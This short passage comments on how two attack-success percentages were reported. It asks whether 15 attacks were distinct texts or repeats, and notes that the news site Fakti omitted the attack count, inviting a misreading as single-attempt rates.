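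Whether the 15 attacks are different texts or repeats of one text also matters, because only repeats would show how reliably an attack works. Fakti, another news site, published the same two percentages without mentioning the 15 attacks, so its readers could easily take them for single-attempt rates.
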